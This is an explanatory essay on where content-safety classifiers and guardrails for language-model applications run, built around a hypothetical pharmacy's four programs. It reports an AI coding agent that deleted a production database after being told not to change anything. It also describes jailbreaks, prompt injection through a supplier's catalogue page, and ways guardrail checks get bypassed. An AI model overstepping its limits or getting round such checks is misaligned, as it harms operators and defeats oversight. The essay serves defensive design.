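# Why content-safety classifiers run outside application code, and what defence in depth means for AI guardrails

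## What a content-safety classifier does and where it can run

Organisations that build products on large language models usually want some control over the text that goes into the model and the text it produces. A guardrail is any control that can block, change or escalate an input, output or action while the system runs. One kind of guardrail is a content-safety classifier, a separate model that scores text or images for categories of harm, such as hate or self-harm. A threshold then turns each score into a decision to allow or block. Many organisations run the classifier as a separate service and enforce its decisions at a point that application code cannot bypass. Whether this arrangement is worth the effort depends partly on how good the classifier is and partly on where it sits in the system.

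A hypothetical pharmacy chain has four programs that call the same language model. The web chat answers customers' questions about medicines. The mobile app does the same and also handles repeat prescriptions. An unattended batch job summarises the day's messages for the pharmacists each night. An ordering agent (a program in which the model decides which tools to use) checks stock levels, reads suppliers' catalogues and places orders.

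### From text to a verdict

Suppose the pharmacy uses Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's classifier service. A program sends the service a piece of text and gets back a severity level for each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. In the worked call in Microsoft's *QuickStart*, the text "I hate you" receives a severity of 2 for hate and 0 for the other three. The operator chooses a threshold for each category, and the filter blocks whatever reaches it. The levels, as Microsoft defines them, work out like this:

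| Severity | What it covers | Threshold at low | Threshold at medium | Threshold at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (0) | No harmful material | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Low (2) | Prejudiced views, mild depictions in fiction, personal experiences | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Medium (4) | Graphic depictions, bullying, promotion of harmful acts | Block | Block | Allow |
| High (6) | Extremist content, explicit depictions, endorsement of serious harm | Block | Block | Block |

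Microsoft sets the default threshold at medium for both prompts and completions, so "I hate you" passes. The filter would block it at the low threshold.

The names of the settings are easy to misread. Microsoft's current documentation labels the low threshold "least restrictive" and the high one "most restrictive", the reverse of what its own definitions imply. In 2025 Microsoft correctly described filtering low, medium and high content as the strictest configuration, but Kumar (2025) reported in *Azure AI Foundry content filtering documentation does not match content filtering UI* that the settings page and the documentation used "high" in opposite senses.

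Even with the right setting, the levels do not always separate the messages a pharmacy would want to block from those it would want to allow. The low level of the sexual category includes medical prescriptions and diagnosis. The low level of the self-harm category includes messages from people who describe their own self-harm and seek professional help, as well as from people who seek instructions for drastic weight loss. A pharmacy would want to help the first group and refuse the second request, but no threshold separates them, because the filter blocks both at low and allows both at medium.

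Other classifiers return a confidence score rather than a severity score. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a free service that scores content from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories, based on the model's confidence that the content belongs there. For a frame from a war film, the service returns 0.86 for violence, which it flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not. A mild insult can therefore score very high if it is clearly an insult. OpenAI also warns that rules based on these scores may need recalibration because it keeps upgrading the underlying model.

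Some classifiers are language models that write their verdict as text. *ExpGuard* (2026) says that Meta's Llama Guard 2 generates a judgment of safe or unsafe and, for unsafe content, names the categories. The model still assigns a probability to "unsafe", and an operator who can read that probability can set a threshold on it.

### Two ways to be wrong

The miss rate is the share of violating items that a classifier lets through. The false-block rate is the share of acceptable items that it blocks. If the classifier blocks every item whose score s is at least the threshold t, then:

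- miss rate m = the probability that s < t, given that the item violates the policy
- false-block rate f = the probability that s ≥ t, given that the item is acceptable

Raising the threshold t can only turn blocks into passes, so the false-block rate falls or stays the same and the miss rate rises or stays the same. Lowering t does the opposite. To improve both rates at once, an operator needs a better classifier.

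The trade-off between false blocks and missed violations is much steeper for some classifiers than for others. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) argues that deployed classifiers often have to keep the false-block rate below 1%, because a service that rejects a tenth of its legitimate queries will lose users. At a false-block rate of 1%, one fine-tuned safety classifier caught 40.0% of the violating items. Reasoning before answering improved its overall accuracy but reduced that share to 13.8%, so choosing by accuracy alone would have favoured the version that missed more violations at this false-block rate.

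The same trade-off appears between models. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested general-purpose language models as moderators on about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Both are small open models not built for moderation. The purpose-built classifiers raised fewer false alarms, though several missed more harmful items when the content fell outside their documented categories.

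Quality also differs within a single classifier. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports a summary score for each category (the area under the precision-recall curve, with a maximum of 1), ranging from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. OpenAI measured these scores when it released the model in September 2024, and they may differ partly because some categories were more common in the test data than others. Microsoft trained and tested its text models on eight languages and warns that accuracy may vary in others, so the error rates are unknown when a customer writes to the pharmacy in Polish.

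All of this assumes that someone has decided what counts as a violation. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) treats some blocks of requests that mention harmful procedures as errors, but acknowledges that many real services might reasonably want them. A question about how much paracetamol is too much is routine for the pharmacy but might not be for a children's homework app.

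### When violations are rare

The share of the pharmacy's blocks that are right depends on how common violations are, as well as on the two error rates. Suppose the four programs together handle 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 violate the policy, and the classifier has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1%. It blocks 900 of the 1,000 violating messages and 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable ones. Only about 8% of those 10,890 blocks are right, so a pharmacist who reviewed them all would read about twelve messages for every real violation.

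In general, if p is the share of messages that violate the policy, then

share of blocks that are right = p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f)

When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is tiny too. The pharmacy's false-block rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for half of its blocks to be correct at the same miss rate. Raising the threshold that far would almost certainly increase the miss rate.

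People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge a detector by its error rates and forget how rare the event is. The size of the effect depends on p, and the 0.1% used here is only an assumption. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) cites earlier studies that put malicious queries at roughly 8% of user queries in real deployments. At that rate, about 89% of the pharmacy classifier's blocks would be right. *StepShield* (2026) tests detectors of AI agents that go rogue. Its best detector catches 95.4% of rogue runs with a false-positive rate of 5.6%, and with 8.1% of runs rogue, 60% of its alerts are right. If only 0.1% of runs were rogue, the same error rates would leave fewer than 2% of alerts right. An operator cannot tell what share of its classifier's blocks are right without estimating p for its own traffic.

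*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows how bad this can get. One of the detectors it tests ranks a hijacked run above a negative one about 88% of the time. Yet when 2% of runs were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct, or 12.2 false alerts for each true one. If 0.1% of runs were attacks, the calculated share of correct alerts would be 0.4%. The share also depended on the kind of harmless traffic. With attacks at 2%, it was 11.7% when all the other runs were plainly benign and 3.9% when they were all hard cases. A pharmacy has many hard cases because its customers ask about overdoses, needles and controlled drugs for good reasons.

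### What there is to inspect

A classifier can read whatever text passes through the system, and an agent has more of it than a chatbot does. Microsoft distinguishes four points:

- user input, the prompt that somebody sends to the model or agent
- tool call, the action and data that the agent proposes to send to a tool
- tool response, the content that comes back from the tool
- output, the final answer to the user

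The pharmacy's web chat, if it uses no tools, has only two checkpoints, input and output. The ordering agent has all four. A branch manager asks it to restock a medicine (user input), the agent proposes a query to a supplier's system (tool call), a catalogue page comes back (tool response), and the agent reports to the manager (output). Microsoft's checks on tool calls and tool responses are still in preview, and an operator has to configure them. If the pharmacy gives the agent its own guardrail that covers only input and output, nothing scans the tool traffic, whatever guardrail the underlying model has. In a separate standard for agents, Microsoft lists five checkpoints, including one for the model and one for the agent's state.

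Attackers use more than one of these points. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes an input that makes the model produce what its rules forbid. For example, a customer might get the web chat to give advice on abusing a medicine.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of instructions from the people it works for. It can arrive in a tool response, for example when a supplier's catalogue page contains a sentence meant to redirect the pharmacy's orders.

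Microsoft offers filters for jailbreaks and "indirect attacks" alongside the four harm categories. These extra filters are needed because an injected instruction may contain nothing hateful, sexual or violent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that the security non-profit OWASP again ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications in August 2026, although few incidents are on record. The pharmacy's error rates of 10% and 1% are for ordinary traffic, and they could be quite different against somebody trying to get past the check.

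### Where the check can live

The earliest place is the model's training, where a developer can train it to decline harmful requests. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) lists such tuning separately from online filtering, which screens text while the system runs. A model trained this way refuses in its answer and produces no separate verdict, so the pharmacy has no threshold to adjust.

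The check can also run in application code. A developer writes middleware, code inside the application that handles each request before or after the main logic, and has it call the classifier. *Azure Content Safety*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, describes a library for this, which sends text to Microsoft's service and marks a category as "triggered" when its severity reaches the threshold. The pharmacy would have to build this into the web chat, the app, the batch job and the agent. SCC DigitalHub's *AI Service Guardrails*, a guide for users of a data and AI platform, notes that coverage then depends on every application implementing the check correctly.

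A gateway is a proxy through which applications send their calls to models. It accepts the same kind of request as the model, so an application mostly just needs a new address to call. In WSO2's *Azure Content Safety Content Moderation*, the gateway passes requests and responses to Microsoft's classifier, with a configurable threshold for each category. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026), whose authors work for a vendor in this field, describes two variants, one with a proxy between the whole application and its users and the other with a small proxy beside each service.

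The last place a classifier can run is the model provider's serving system. In Microsoft's Foundry, the filter runs alongside the model and checks the prompt before the model receives it and the completion before the caller does. If the filter blocks either one, the caller gets an error. François and colleagues observe that most closed models that companies serve over an API have built-in safety mechanisms, such as input and output filters. If the pharmacy moved to an open model on its own servers, it would have to supply those filters itself.

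Microsoft's classifier is used in three of these four places: behind Mozilla.ai's library, behind WSO2's gateway and inside Foundry. Given the same text and thresholds, it should make the same mistakes in each. The placement determines which of the pharmacy's calls reach the classifier. Because a verdict doesn't block anything by itself, a component has to act on it, and the placement also determines which one.

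## Returning a verdict and enforcing it

"A separate moderation service" can mean either a service that applications may call or a check that every request must go through before it reaches the model. People easily confuse the two because both can use the same classifier. A service that applications may call is a detector, which returns a verdict and leaves the caller to act on it. A mandatory check also needs an enforcement point, the component that allows or blocks a request based on the verdict. When the pharmacy's web chat sends a customer's message to a moderation API (an interface that other programs can call), the web chat is the enforcement point.

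### What the application still controls

Suppose a developer adds a moderation API to the web chat. The code sends each message to the API, reads the verdict, then either calls the model or shows a refusal. These steps all run in the web chat's own code, where the developer can change them. The team behind the batch job might leave out the API call because no customer reads the nightly summaries. The mobile app's team might log verdicts without blocking anything for a trial period, and never end the trial. In both cases, the moderation service would keep running normally.

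A team that calls a guardrail service still has to make the call correctly and act on the result. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) describes a call that checks any text against a guardrail the customer has set up, without running a model. The caller has to state whether the text is an input or an output. The reply contains an overall action, either "GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED" or "NONE", and a list of findings. In one of Amazon's examples, a user asks how to invest for retirement, and the finding for the topic "Fiduciary Advice" carries the action "BLOCKED". Amazon hasn't blocked the request at that point, so the application has to show the prepared refusal included in the reply and not call the model.

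ApplyGuardrail can also mask personal data, and the mistake is easier to make there. The reply contains a new copy of the text, such as "Hi, my name is {NAME}", which the application has to use in place of the original. If the web chat checks a customer's message and then forwards the original it still has in memory, the model receives the name anyway.

An application may not get a verdict if it exceeds the screening service's quota. Google's Model Armor has a default quota of 1,200 requests a minute for each project, according to Google Cloud. An application that checks both the prompt and the response reaches that limit at 600 exchanges a minute. Further calls can return an error, and the application's error handling then determines whether the message goes through.

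### One classifier, sold in two forms

The large cloud providers sell both checks that return a verdict and checks that enforce it, and Google explains the difference most explicitly. When an application calls Model Armor directly, the service "functions only as a detector", according to Google Cloud, and the application can use the result to block or allow. When a customer connects Model Armor to Google's platform for running Gemini models, the platform sends it prompts and responses and can block them with no change to the application's code. Google calls this inline enforcement. A table in an earlier version of Google Cloud's documentation labelled the direct interface "Detector" and the model platform "Inline enforcement". The same table listed "Yes" for both under "Inspect and block", although only the application can block when it uses the direct interface.

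A classifier can be on the path of a call without blocking anything. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes "floor settings", which apply a baseline check to a project's calls through the platform's main generation method, even when the calling code does not request it. The standard command for turning them on starts Model Armor in inspect-only mode, so a pharmacy that ran only that command would have its calls checked but not blocked. An administrator has to run another command to turn on blocking.

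Jonathan (2026), in *What is the architectural relationship between Azure AI Content Safety*, asked on Microsoft's support forum whether Content Safety was the same thing as the guardrails in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for models and agents. A Microsoft moderator replied that Content Safety is the underlying detection service. A customer who calls it directly decides when to call it, what to check and how to handle the result, whereas Foundry's guardrails use the same models and enforce the policy automatically. For models, however, Microsoft lists an "annotate" action alongside "annotate and block", so a Foundry guardrail can also label content and leave the application to handle it.

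Amazon's second form falls between the two. AWS's *Use cases for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes how a caller can name a guardrail in the request to the model, and Bedrock, Amazon's model service, then applies it to the prompt and the response. The application can't ignore the verdict, but it can leave the guardrail out of the request. An administrator can reject calls that omit it by using the access rule in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025).

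| Product | What starts the check | What acts on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Model Armor, called directly | The application | The application |
| Model Armor floor settings | Google's model platform | The platform, if an administrator has turned blocking on |
| ApplyGuardrail | The application | The application |
| Guardrail named in a Bedrock model request | The application, by naming it | Bedrock |
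| Azure AI Content Safety, called directly | The application | The application |
| Foundry guardrail | Foundry | Foundry, if the action includes blocking |

An application may have good reasons to call a detector directly. Model Armor's direct interface can screen documents and images, while its integration with the model platform handles only text. The Microsoft moderator likewise listed image moderation and custom categories as features that Foundry's guardrails did not offer in April 2026. If customers send the pharmacy photographs of their prescriptions, the mobile app may have to call the detector itself. An application that calls the detector can also check a question before searching any documents, and it can respond to a verdict by asking the model to try again or passing the case to a pharmacist, as well as by blocking. An organisation could reasonably use both forms, with a basic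 check on the path and extra calls where an application needs them.

### Decision points and enforcement points

Access control, the part of computer security that deals with who may use what, already has terms for these roles. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US standards institute NIST, describes a policy decision point and a policy enforcement point, concepts that come partly from an older standard called XACML. Within the decision point, a policy engine applies the organisation's rules to a request and logs the result, and a policy administrator then instructs the enforcement point to open or close the connection. The enforcement point sits between the requester and the resource.

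Rose and colleagues give the example of an airport, where every passenger goes through a security checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area beyond it is then trusted. The checkpoint can't apply more rules to what happens behind it, so they want the trusted area to be as small as possible and the checkpoint to be close to the resource. By that reasoning, a gateway directly in front of the model is better placed than a check at the entrance to the web chat, because the batch job doesn't go through the web chat.

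The comparison with content classifiers has limits. An access-control decision rests mostly on who is asking, from what device and under what circumstances, whereas a classifier judges what a text means. An enforcement point that carried out every verdict perfectly would therefore still pass the violating messages that the classifier missed. Rose and colleagues also restrict their principles to work within and between organisations and exclude anonymous members of the public. The terms still fit the pharmacy's gateway because its callers are the pharmacy's own four programs.

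The threshold is separate from the score, so scoring, deciding and enforcing can happen in different places.

In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced the InvokeGuardrailChecks call. Amazon's reason is that an agent may take dozens of steps for one request, with different risks at each. The pharmacy's ordering agent could check for injected instructions when a supplier's catalogue page comes back, and for personal data before it sends an order. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, the service returns a number between 0 and 1 for each check and does not "block, pass, or redact content". The agent's developers choose the threshold and write the code that acts on it, so the application both makes the decision and enforces it. With ApplyGuardrail, Amazon's service makes the decision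 using settings the customer has stored there, and the application only has to enforce it.

Microsoft's gateway product, API Management, divides the work differently, leaving the scoring to a separate classifier service while the gateway decides what to do and enforces it. Microsoft documents a gateway policy that sends the text of a request to Azure AI Content Safety for scoring. The gateway holds a threshold for each category and returns an error to the application if the text reaches it. The gateway can also check a response that the model sends piece by piece. If it detects a violation there, it stops forwarding the text without returning an error, so the customer may already have read the beginning.

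### Independent in what sense?

A team that describes its classifier as independent of the application could mean any of these:

- **Its own process.** The classifier runs as a separate program. The pharmacy can update it without releasing a new version of the web chat, and a crash in the web chat does not take it down.
- **Its own owner.** People outside the application team choose the categories and thresholds, and the application team cannot change them.
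- **Its own place on the path.** A request cannot reach the model without crossing the check.

Real arrangements often separate a check from the application in some ways but not others. A moderation API that the web chat calls runs in its own process and may have its own owner, but it has no place of its own on the request path. That place matters most for any guarantee about all requests, because a check cannot stop a request that never reaches it.

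**A library that the security team maintains.** *Bedrock Guardrails*, another documentation page from Mozilla.ai, describes a library that gives applications a uniform way to call Amazon's ApplyGuardrail, while the policy stays in the customer's Amazon account. Suppose the pharmacy's security team maintains a library like this and controls the policy. The classifier then runs in its own process, but the code that acts on its verdict runs inside each application. The application team decides whether to include the library, which version to use and what to do with the result. If the batch job's developers never include it, the security team's rules do not apply to the nightly summaries, and the security team may not find out. The library can therefore help detect unsafe content, but it can't make applications run the check or act on the verdict. It is still worth having, because four teams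 sharing tested code will probably make fewer mistakes than if each team wrote its own.

**A gateway that each application team configures.** A team that controls the gateway's configuration may be able to bypass its checks, even though the gateway is a separate program and requests do go through it. In API Management, an administrator can set the content-safety policy for the whole gateway, for a workspace (a group of APIs that one team manages), for a product or for a single API. A narrower policy inherits the broader ones through the base element, a line in its configuration that Microsoft includes by default. A Microsoft employee, budzynski (2025), warned in *Enforce or Audit Policy Inheritance in API Management* that without that line, developers can "inadvertently (or intentionally)" bypass the policies set higher up.

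Microsoft promotes workspaces partly because they give each API team its own administrative permissions. If the ordering agent's team had these permissions and deleted the line, the agent's requests would still pass through the gateway, but without the central check. An organisation can guard against this with a built-in Microsoft rule that audits or enforces inheritance. The security team then controls the check again, provided the application teams cannot switch off that rule too.

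If a customer can switch off a provider's filter, the filter's independence depends on who in the customer's organization can do so. Microsoft lets only customers it has approved turn off the harm filters on the models it sells directly. Google lets an administrator remove the model platform from a project's floor settings with one command. If only the pharmacy's security team can make these changes, the filter is independent of the developers, as the pharmacy wants. But it is not independent of the pharmacy itself, which matters to a provider that wants to stop its customers from misusing the model.

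People who can't switch a filter off may still have permissions that let them weaken the check. In Google's Model Armor, a request that names its own template (a saved set of filter settings) uses that template instead of the floor settings, so the strength of the check depends on who can create templates and what settings Google lets them choose. In Foundry, an agent's own guardrail replaces the one on its model. If the pharmacy's security team set a strict guardrail on the model, anyone who can assign guardrails to the ordering agent could override it with a weaker one without changing the model's settings.

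## The argument for enforcing outside application code

The pharmacy's security team wants to assure management that the classifier checks every call to the language model. Four other teams write the programs that make those calls. The usual argument for a check outside application code starts from this situation:

1. An organisation reaches its models through many code paths, which many teams write.
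2. A check inside an application protects only the paths that call it.
3. Application code changes often, and anyone who can change it can remove the check.
4. All the paths meet at some point before the model.
5. Someone outside the application teams can own a check at that point, control its versions and keep its logs.

The security team can therefore support its assurance only by enforcing the check where the paths meet. Even then, it can assure only that the check runs, because the classifier will still miss some violating messages.

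### The reference monitor

The reasoning is more than fifty years old. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would be writing their own programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the work of an expert panel on this problem. The panel worried most about a legitimate user who writes a program to get at other people's data, since a barrier around the computer does nothing against someone already inside. Its answer was the reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user is allowed to do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does this:

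- nobody can tamper with it
- the system always invokes it
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely

GCOS III, an operating system of the time, failed this test. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended that check when running most of the operating system's code. Under Anderson's rule, any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must also be tamper-proof and verifiable. GCOS III and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely.

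The same rule applies if the pharmacy exempts its batch job from the gateway's check because no customer reads the summaries. The pharmacy then relies on the batch job's own code to keep prohibited text from reaching the model. Someone would have to verify that code and protect it against changes, which is the work the gateway was supposed to save.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave the name complete mediation to the principle that a system must check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. For the pharmacy, that would cover the script somebody runs by hand to redo a failed night's summaries. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of reusing earlier results to save time, because permissions can change. If the gateway stores verdicts for repeated messages, it has to discard them whenever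 the security team changes a threshold.

### Testing the premises on the pharmacy

The pharmacy has many paths and many teams. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues describe larger organisations where different departments run chatbots, coding tools and analysis agents, each with its own model and security measures, and where developers often put features ahead of security. They have a commercial interest in this argument because they sell a remedy, but simple arithmetic supports it. If each team has a 95% chance of building the check correctly, and the teams' mistakes are independent, there is an 81% chance that all four of the pharmacy's programs will have a correct check. For an organisation with forty programs, the chance is 13%. A shared library would improve these odds.

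The premise fails for a shop with one small web chat in which a single function calls the model. A check in that function covers every call, and the developer can confirm this by reading a page of code. SCC DigitalHub recommends putting checks inside the application when there is only one application and its rules are simple. A gateway would give the shop another service to run without protecting any more calls.

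A check inside an application protects only the paths that call it, and an application can have more paths than its developers realise. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and found access checks in individual tools instead of around the whole process, so a file write that the file tool refused could still go through the command line. The pharmacy's ordering agent might call the model to plan an order, summarise a catalogue page and recover from an error, and a check in the planning step would miss the other two calls.

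The effect of frequent changes depends on how often a release breaks something. Suppose each of the four programs has a new release every week, and one release in 500 accidentally disables the check. The chance that at least one of the year's 208 releases disables it is about 34%. For a gateway with twelve releases a year and the same odds, the chance is about 2.4%, but one bad release there would disable the check for all four programs.

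The pharmacy can also stop developers from deliberately removing a check. It could require the security team to approve changes to the relevant code, or have its release system reject any version without the check. Either measure weakens the premise that whoever can change the application can remove the check. But both measures are also controls outside the application code. They are harder to get right than a gateway, because the security team or release system has to determine from the source code whether the check will work.

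The premise that all paths meet before the model needs the most work to make true. Calls to a single provider do meet at that provider, but they meet at a point the pharmacy controls only if the pharmacy arranges it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a gateway for agents' tool calls, acknowledges that the gateway governs only the tools routed through it. It offers three remedies, from weakest to strongest:

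- A program scans the agents' configuration files and reports an error if an agent has both the gateway and a built-in tool that does the same job.
- The operator puts the agent on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway.
- The gateway alone holds the passwords and keys, and uses them only after it has authorised a call, so a tool that goes around it has no credentials.

The pharmacy could treat its key for the model provider the same way. If a developer then connected the web chat directly to the provider, the provider would reject the call.

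An operating system can also enforce the network restriction. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) compares this with a wrapper, which is code that developers put around each tool to send its calls through a check. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, its calls go unchecked, but the paper explains that the operating system still refuses the tool's network calls. The restriction doesn't cover files, shared memory or messages between processes on the same machine, so it would not stop a program from using a model running on that machine.

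The premise is false when the model runs on a customer's own device. If the pharmacy builds a small model into its mobile app so that customers can ask about medicines offline, the questions and answers never leave the phone, which the customer controls. The pharmacy can put a check in the app and make it awkward to remove, but it can't enforce that check anywhere it controls.

The last premise is that someone other than the application's developers can own the check. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, recommends a design from access control that adds a policy information point to the decision and enforcement points described earlier. This third part stores the rules, so the security team can change them without touching the application. But the design can't supply a separate owner. In a pharmacy with three developers, the same people would probably look after the web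 chat and the gateway. The gateway would still help them catch accidental omissions, but they could switch the check off on a busy day.

### Whether other arrangements can support the claim

The word "only" in the conclusion is too strong if it means that a check inside an application can never cover every call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes an authorisation check for agents' tool calls that can run as middleware, as a small proxy beside the application or in a central gateway. The security property is the same in all three places, provided every call with side effects passes through the check and the policy stays outside the channel the agent uses. The paper's evaluation used the middleware version.

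The placement of the checks changes the evidence the security team needs. If the checks ran inside the applications, the team would have to inspect four programs and repeat the inspection at each of the 208 releases a year. With a gateway, it has to inspect the gateway, the network rules and the list of people who hold keys.

Special hardware can provide a different kind of evidence. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who claims to run a guardrail but skips or misconfigures it. In the proposed system, the developer runs the agent and a publicly available guardrail inside a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. As the program loads, the hardware computes a hash, a short code that would be different if anyone had changed the program. It signs a statement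 containing that hash and a second hash that covers the response. A user can compare the first hash with one computed from the published code.

The verification detected every simulated attack, including all ten attempts to modify the guardrail and all 100 attempts to alter a response. The system increased running time by 34% on average and needed a server that cost about 18 times as much per hour as a basic one.

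An application can therefore prove that its own check ran, which is an exception to the conclusion. But each proof covers only one response, and something has to reject responses that lack one. If the pharmacy used a gateway for this, it would again be enforcing at a common point. For four ordinary programs whose code keeps changing, a common point is probably the only practical way to support the security team's claim.

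### How much of Anderson's standard a classifier can meet

If the pharmacy controls the network exit and the keys, a classifier service can meet the requirement that the system always invokes it. The service can also be tamper-proof in the sense that application developers cannot change its program or thresholds.

The text a classifier reads is harder to protect than the service that runs the classifier. The verdict depends on how that text is worded, so a person who can't alter the service can still try to influence the result. Li and colleagues found, for example, that a model-based permission monitor for a coding agent received text that the agent controlled.

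Rules written into the model's own instructions are much weaker. Li and colleagues conclude that such rules meet none of Anderson's requirements. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and cites a coding agent that deleted a production database after being clearly told not to change anything. If the pharmacy banned advice on abusing medicines only in the web chat's prompt, the model applying the rule would be the same one a customer was trying to manipulate.

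Only part of the service can meet the requirement for complete analysis and testing. People can read and thoroughly test the enforcement code, which compares a score with a threshold and then forwards or refuses the request. They can't do the same for the classifier. Cloudflare introduced guardrails for its gateway with a version of Llama Guard 3 that has 8 billion parameters, according to Liao in *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*. Even a much smaller network couldn't be verified, because verifying a program requires an exact statement of what it should do, and nobody has an exact definition of "harmful".

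Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to avoid both difficulties by verifying only a classifier's last step. They trained three toxicity classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier turns a text into a long list of numbers. The last step multiplies each number by a weight w, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum z into a score between 0 and 1 that always rises with z.

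The researchers ran 10,000 harmful texts through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting lists of numbers, so that each number had a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The lowest sum anywhere in the box is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If even this sum gives a score above the threshold, the classifier is certain to flag everything in the box. None of the three classifiers passed, either with one large box or with several smaller ones.

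The failures don't prove that real harmful messages would get through. A box drawn around 10,000 points contains a lot of empty space, and some of the failing points may not correspond to any sentence. Kezins and colleagues could not turn the failing points back into text. Even a pass would have covered only the last step, and only harmful texts whose numbers fell inside the box.

Testing can reveal a system's flaws, but finding none does not show that the system is secure. Anderson observed this about teams who try to break into systems, and Kezins and colleagues make the same point about red-teaming, in which testers attack a classifier to find its weaknesses.

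A designer can come closer to Anderson's third requirement by leaving out the neural network. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a monitor for agents' actions that follows his criteria and makes its decisions without a model. Each decision depends on a single string of text, so it is easy to analyse. According to the paper, however, an adversary can get around the monitor's pattern matcher, and the monitor is only partly tamper-proof. The pharmacy could similarly replace its classifier with a list of banned words. It could verify the list completely, but a customer could get around it with a synonym. Baracaldo advises using exact mechanisms for exact rules and accepting a trained classifier, despite its lack of guarantees, for something as vague as hateful speech.

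An operator can verify the record of a decision. *KNOX* (2026) describes a system that produces signed records of the checks on an agent's actions. When a regulation requires judgment, the record shows which model acted as judge, its input and its answer. Anyone who verifies the record can be confident that the judge gave that answer, but only testing can show how often such answers are right. Records from the pharmacy's gateway can similarly show that a particular version of the classifier gave a message a score of 0.3, that the threshold was 0.5, and that the gateway let the message through.

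### Other reasons to share one service

Organisations also share a classifier service for reasons largely unrelated to proving that it checks every call. An optional detector would provide many of the same benefits.

One of these is a single policy. Liao, who was announcing a Cloudflare product, points out that model providers build different safety features into their models. If the pharmacy switched the web chat to another provider, customers might get looser or stricter filtering that nobody chose. A gateway can apply the same categories to every provider. This is much more useful to an organisation with several providers than to one with a single contract.

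Collecting the rules in one place also makes conflicts easier to see, though it doesn't settle them. In Baracaldo's example, one rule stops an agent from sending emails while another requires it to message an emergency contact when a user is at risk of self-harm.

Saltzer and Schroeder also proposed a principle of least common mechanism, which says that users should depend on as few shared parts as possible. They recommended a library that each user can treat as their own over a procedure that the operating system runs for everybody. Users who distrust the library can replace it or do without it, so a mistake in it need not harm them.

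For content safety, the pharmacy wants to take this freedom away from its application teams, so the recommendation doesn't apply. The warning about mistakes is still relevant, because a badly chosen threshold at the gateway would affect customers, pharmacists and suppliers' orders at once.

Faster updates are a more practical benefit. Suppose customers start using a new slang term for a controlled drug and the classifier misses it. With a shared service, the security team can install an improved classifier once. If each program contained its own copy, four teams would have to prepare releases, and the mobile app's copy would stay out of date until customers installed the new version. An optional detector can be updated just as quickly, but changing the web chat from logging flagged content to blocking it would still require a release.

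Sharing a classifier also saves hardware. SCC DigitalHub notes that an organisation can load a large safety classifier once instead of once for each copy of an application. At two bytes per parameter, a classifier with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, so separate copies for the pharmacy's four programs would need about 64 gigabytes. There is no such saving if the pharmacy pays an outside provider for each check.

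Common logs matter more to the main argument. Cloudflare's gateway attaches the original request's identifier to each safety evaluation, so an investigator can match the two. Baracaldo also recommends shared error codes, like the 404 that web servers return for a missing page. When a customer complains about a refusal, a pharmacist could find the message, the scores and the decision in one place instead of searching four sets of records. The security team could also show which version of the classifier checked a particular call. The gateway logs only the calls that reach it, so the team would have to compare its total with the model provider's usage records to find out whether any calls had bypassed it.

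## How a bypass changes the guarantee

A bypass is any path by which a request reaches the model, or an output reaches its destination, without being checked. The pharmacy's security team has to be careful about what it promises management, because a single bypass can make a broadly worded promise false, and the gateway doesn't log calls that go around it.

### What the guarantee promises

An enforced classifier can support a guarantee that it scores every model call in a stated scope, under a stated policy version, before the call's result has any effect.

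The scope defines which calls the guarantee covers. "Every call that our four programs make to our provider" is a narrower promise than "every call that the pharmacy makes to a language model". The second would also cover calls from a script that an analyst runs on a laptop.

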